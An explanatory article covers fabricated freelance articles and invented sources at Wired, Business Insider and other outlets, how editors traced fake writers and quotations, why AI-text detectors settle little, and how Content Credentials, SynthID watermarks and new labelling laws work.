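Wired had acted months before the others. Tobitt's *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'* quotes the magazine's explanation. The writer, Blanchard, answered the editors' notes promptly and politely, so nothing alarmed them before publication. Then Blanchard couldn't supply the details the payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor grew suspicious and ran the article through two detectors, and both classified it as probably human-written. Staff checked the story's details anyway, and Wired retracted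 it after further checks by its head of research.

Wired admitted that the article did not get a proper fact-check or an edit by a senior editor, though new contributors should generally get both. A fact-checker would probably have searched for Jessica Hu, who had supposedly "made a name for herself" by conducting ceremonies on streaming platforms.

### What the detectors missed

Wired didn't name its two detectors. They may have missed unedited chatbot text, or a person may have reworked the chatbot's text. Suppose the editor was already 80% sure that the article was AI-generated, and that a detector rarely flags human work. If the detector catches 80% of AI articles, a "human" result lowers the editor's confidence to about 45%. If it catches only a third of reworked AI text, as Binoculars did with mixed essays, that confidence falls only to about 73%.

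More importantly, a detector estimates whether a person or an AI wrote the text, but Wired also needed to know whether the people in the article existed. A human writer could have invented a fictional person like Jessica Hu too.

Business Insider's removal of a larger group of essays raised the same problem. Its editor-in-chief told staff that the site had removed them because of concerns about the writers' identities or truthfulness. The Daily Beast ran the essays through detection software, which didn't classify them as written word for word by AI. According to Slashdot's *Wired Retracts Article By 'AI Freelancer'*, a Business Insider spokesperson told the Washington Post that the company hadn't determined whether AI had produced the essays, and that detectors were often unreliable. In both cases, the evidence for fabrication is strong, but the evidence for AI is weaker and consists mainly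 of the writing style and how easily a chatbot could have produced such stories.

The essays also contradicted one another, which readers could notice without software. "Stevensen" had two daughters and a son in one essay and only "sons" in another four months later. "Nate Giovanni" had two daughters and a small son in December, and two sons and a newborn in March. "Giovanni" also listed London among the countries the family had visited.

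### Tracing an author and the people quoted

The Local, an online magazine in Toronto, published the fullest account of such a check. In autumn 2025 its editor, Nicholas Hune-Brown, asked freelancers for stories about private health care and received a promising pitch from "Victoria Goldiee". He looked closely at the writer only after the editors had decided to commission the story.

Hune-Brown first searched for Goldiee's name alongside the names of the three Canadian publications Goldiee claimed to have worked for, and found nothing. When asked for examples, Goldiee sent a link to a newsletter published by one of them, The Walrus. The newsletter didn't have Goldiee's name on it, and someone at The Walrus confirmed that Goldiee didn't write it.

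Hune-Brown then contacted a doctor whom Goldiee claimed to have interviewed, and the doctor had never heard of the writer. People quoted in Goldiee's published articles gave similar answers. Elaine Sutherland, a retired law professor quoted in the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland, didn't remember speaking to Goldiee, but said the quotation was "the sort of thing I might say". Three of the designers and architects quoted in the magazine Dwell denied, directly or through representatives, that they had given interviews.

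A plausible quotation is not evidence that anyone said it. A language model can produce a typical opinion for a well-known expert, and the Scottish journal's editor said the quotations had raised no suspicion because they were what he would have expected. Searching for the exact words can show whether a writer copied them from elsewhere, but only the person quoted or a recording can confirm an interview, and the person may not remember. Another architect quoted in Dwell didn't remember talking to Goldiee, but couldn't rule it out and was happy with the quotation.

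Some of Goldiee's work was sound. A publicist confirmed that a writer with that name had interviewed the actor Nico Santos for Vogue Philippines, but one genuine interview doesn't show that a writer's other articles are genuine. A personal essay in the Guardian was hard to check because it contained no quotations. The Guardian took it down pending review after Hune-Brown got in touch, and Dwell and the Scottish journal withdrew their articles.

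Hune-Brown finally arranged a video call, which Goldiee changed to a voice call ten minutes beforehand. Goldiee said a personal assistant had interviewed the doctor, and hung up when Hune-Brown mentioned the Scottish professor. Agreeing to a call isn't proof of honesty either. In The Tyee's *AI Scam Story Pitches Newsrooms* (2026), an editor at another Canadian publication was almost certain a pitch was not serious journalism, but the sender readily agreed to a video call.

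The editors who turned Blanchard down used simpler tests. One received two scholarly papers as samples of Blanchard's work, searched for their titles and found that other people had written them. Wikipedia's editors check for invented references the same way. Another rejected the pitch and, to be helpful, described an imaginary interviewee who would have suited the story. Blanchard wrote back promising to interview that person.

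Readers can do most of this without an editor's help, but they should look up people who are supposedly well known, because many ordinary people leave no trace online, while a person with 100,000 followers must leave one. Suppose that searches fail to find 80% of invented people, 20% of real private individuals and 2% of real public figures. A failed search then multiplies the odds that the person is invented by 4 for a supposed private individual and by 40 for a supposed public figure.

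Finding a real person with the right name doesn't confirm a source unless the other details match too. A search for Kayla Reed, SFGate's supposed Disneyland star, first turned up a woman with 230 followers who had once taken her children there. The climate magazine Outrider published an article by Goldiee that quoted a "Terry Collins" of the University of California. A real Terry Collins runs an institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and he said he had never communicated with Goldiee.

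Earlier publication is weaker evidence than it looks. One editor who had rejected Blanchard admitted that links to work in well-known magazines might have been persuasive. Those magazines hadn't checked the writer properly, so the links would only have repeated their mistake. Mashable and Fast Company also followed up Wired's wedding story, so a reader who looked for other coverage would have found some. As with the Afghan earthquake pictures, repetition confirms a story only if somebody has added new evidence.

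### Content Credentials

An honest photographer can make these checks unnecessary by keeping a record of where a picture came from. Tarre (2026), in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*, describes Content Credentials (technical name C2PA) as an industry standard for recording how people created and edited a piece of media.

A camera or editing program that supports the standard attaches a record to the file, listing the device or software and any changes. It also calculates a hash, a short code based on the picture's data that changes if even one pixel does. It then signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone's software can check the signature with the matching public key, then recalculate the hash to see whether the picture has changed since. When someone edits the picture in a program that follows the standard, the program adds its own signed entry.

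The signature identifies who signed the record, but it doesn't prove that the scene was real. If someone photographed a screen showing the fake bridge, the camera could correctly record that it had taken a photograph.

Content Credentials are also easy to lose, because programs usually store them in the file's metadata, which a screenshot doesn't copy. Most photographs never had them, so a viewer can conclude almost nothing from a missing record. A valid record from a camera is good evidence that the picture is a photograph. Google's Gemini chatbot can read Content Credentials, according to the EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters. Search Engine Journal reports that Meta plans to use them to mark Instagram pictures that were taken with a camera, including those from Google's Pixel phones.

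### Watermarks and who can read them

SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, survives a screenshot because it is in the picture itself. One neural network changes the pixels too slightly for people to see, and a second detects the pattern. Google also designed the mark to survive cropping, compression and filters (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*).

In October 2025 Google DeepMind's researchers reported tests of a version of SynthID made for outside companies. Under the harshest alterations they tried, the detector still found 99.72% of the watermarks, with false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked pictures. The next best method found 83.37%. In early October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector to anyone who signs in. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presents it as a way to recognise content made with tools from Google and its partners.

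The partners so far are OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Apple's models will follow "soon" (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). People can also check a file through the Gemini app, Google Lens or the Chrome browser, and OpenAI has its own verification tool. The detector checks pictures, video and sound but not text, so it would not have helped Wired.

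A "watermark detected" result means that software from one of these companies probably generated or edited the file. A genuine news photograph could carry the mark if somebody used AI to remove a lamp-post from it. Finding the original with a reverse image search would show how much had changed.

A picture may get a "not detected" result because it is real, because its generator doesn't add the mark, or because it was made before its generator began adding the mark. OpenAI adopted SynthID in 2026, so a bridge picture made with ChatGPT in December 2025 would not have the mark. Heavy editing can also damage the mark, and Indicator, a publication about digital deception, warns of websites that claim to remove it.

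A missing SynthID mark is weak evidence that a picture isn't AI-generated. Suppose that a tenth of pictures are AI-generated, that half of those carry the mark, and that the detector performs as well as it did in Google's test. About 98% of the pictures it flagged would be AI-generated, but so would about 5% of those it didn't flag, compared with 10% of all pictures before the check. If only a fifth of AI pictures carried the mark, about 8% of the unflagged pictures would be AI-generated. In either case, the detector would rarely miss a mark, and most of the AI pictures it didn't flag would never have had one.

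### Labelling duties in force

China has required labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. AI services there must add a visible label to content that could mislead people and a hidden one to the file's metadata, and online platforms must check for these labels.

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that offer generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed more time for generators already on the market. People who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Publishers must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. An edited magazine article would therefore usually need no label, even if the editor did not notice that a chatbot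 wrote it.

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, takes effect on the same date. It requires the largest providers to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated pictures, video and sound, and to offer a free tool that can read it. It doesn't cover text.
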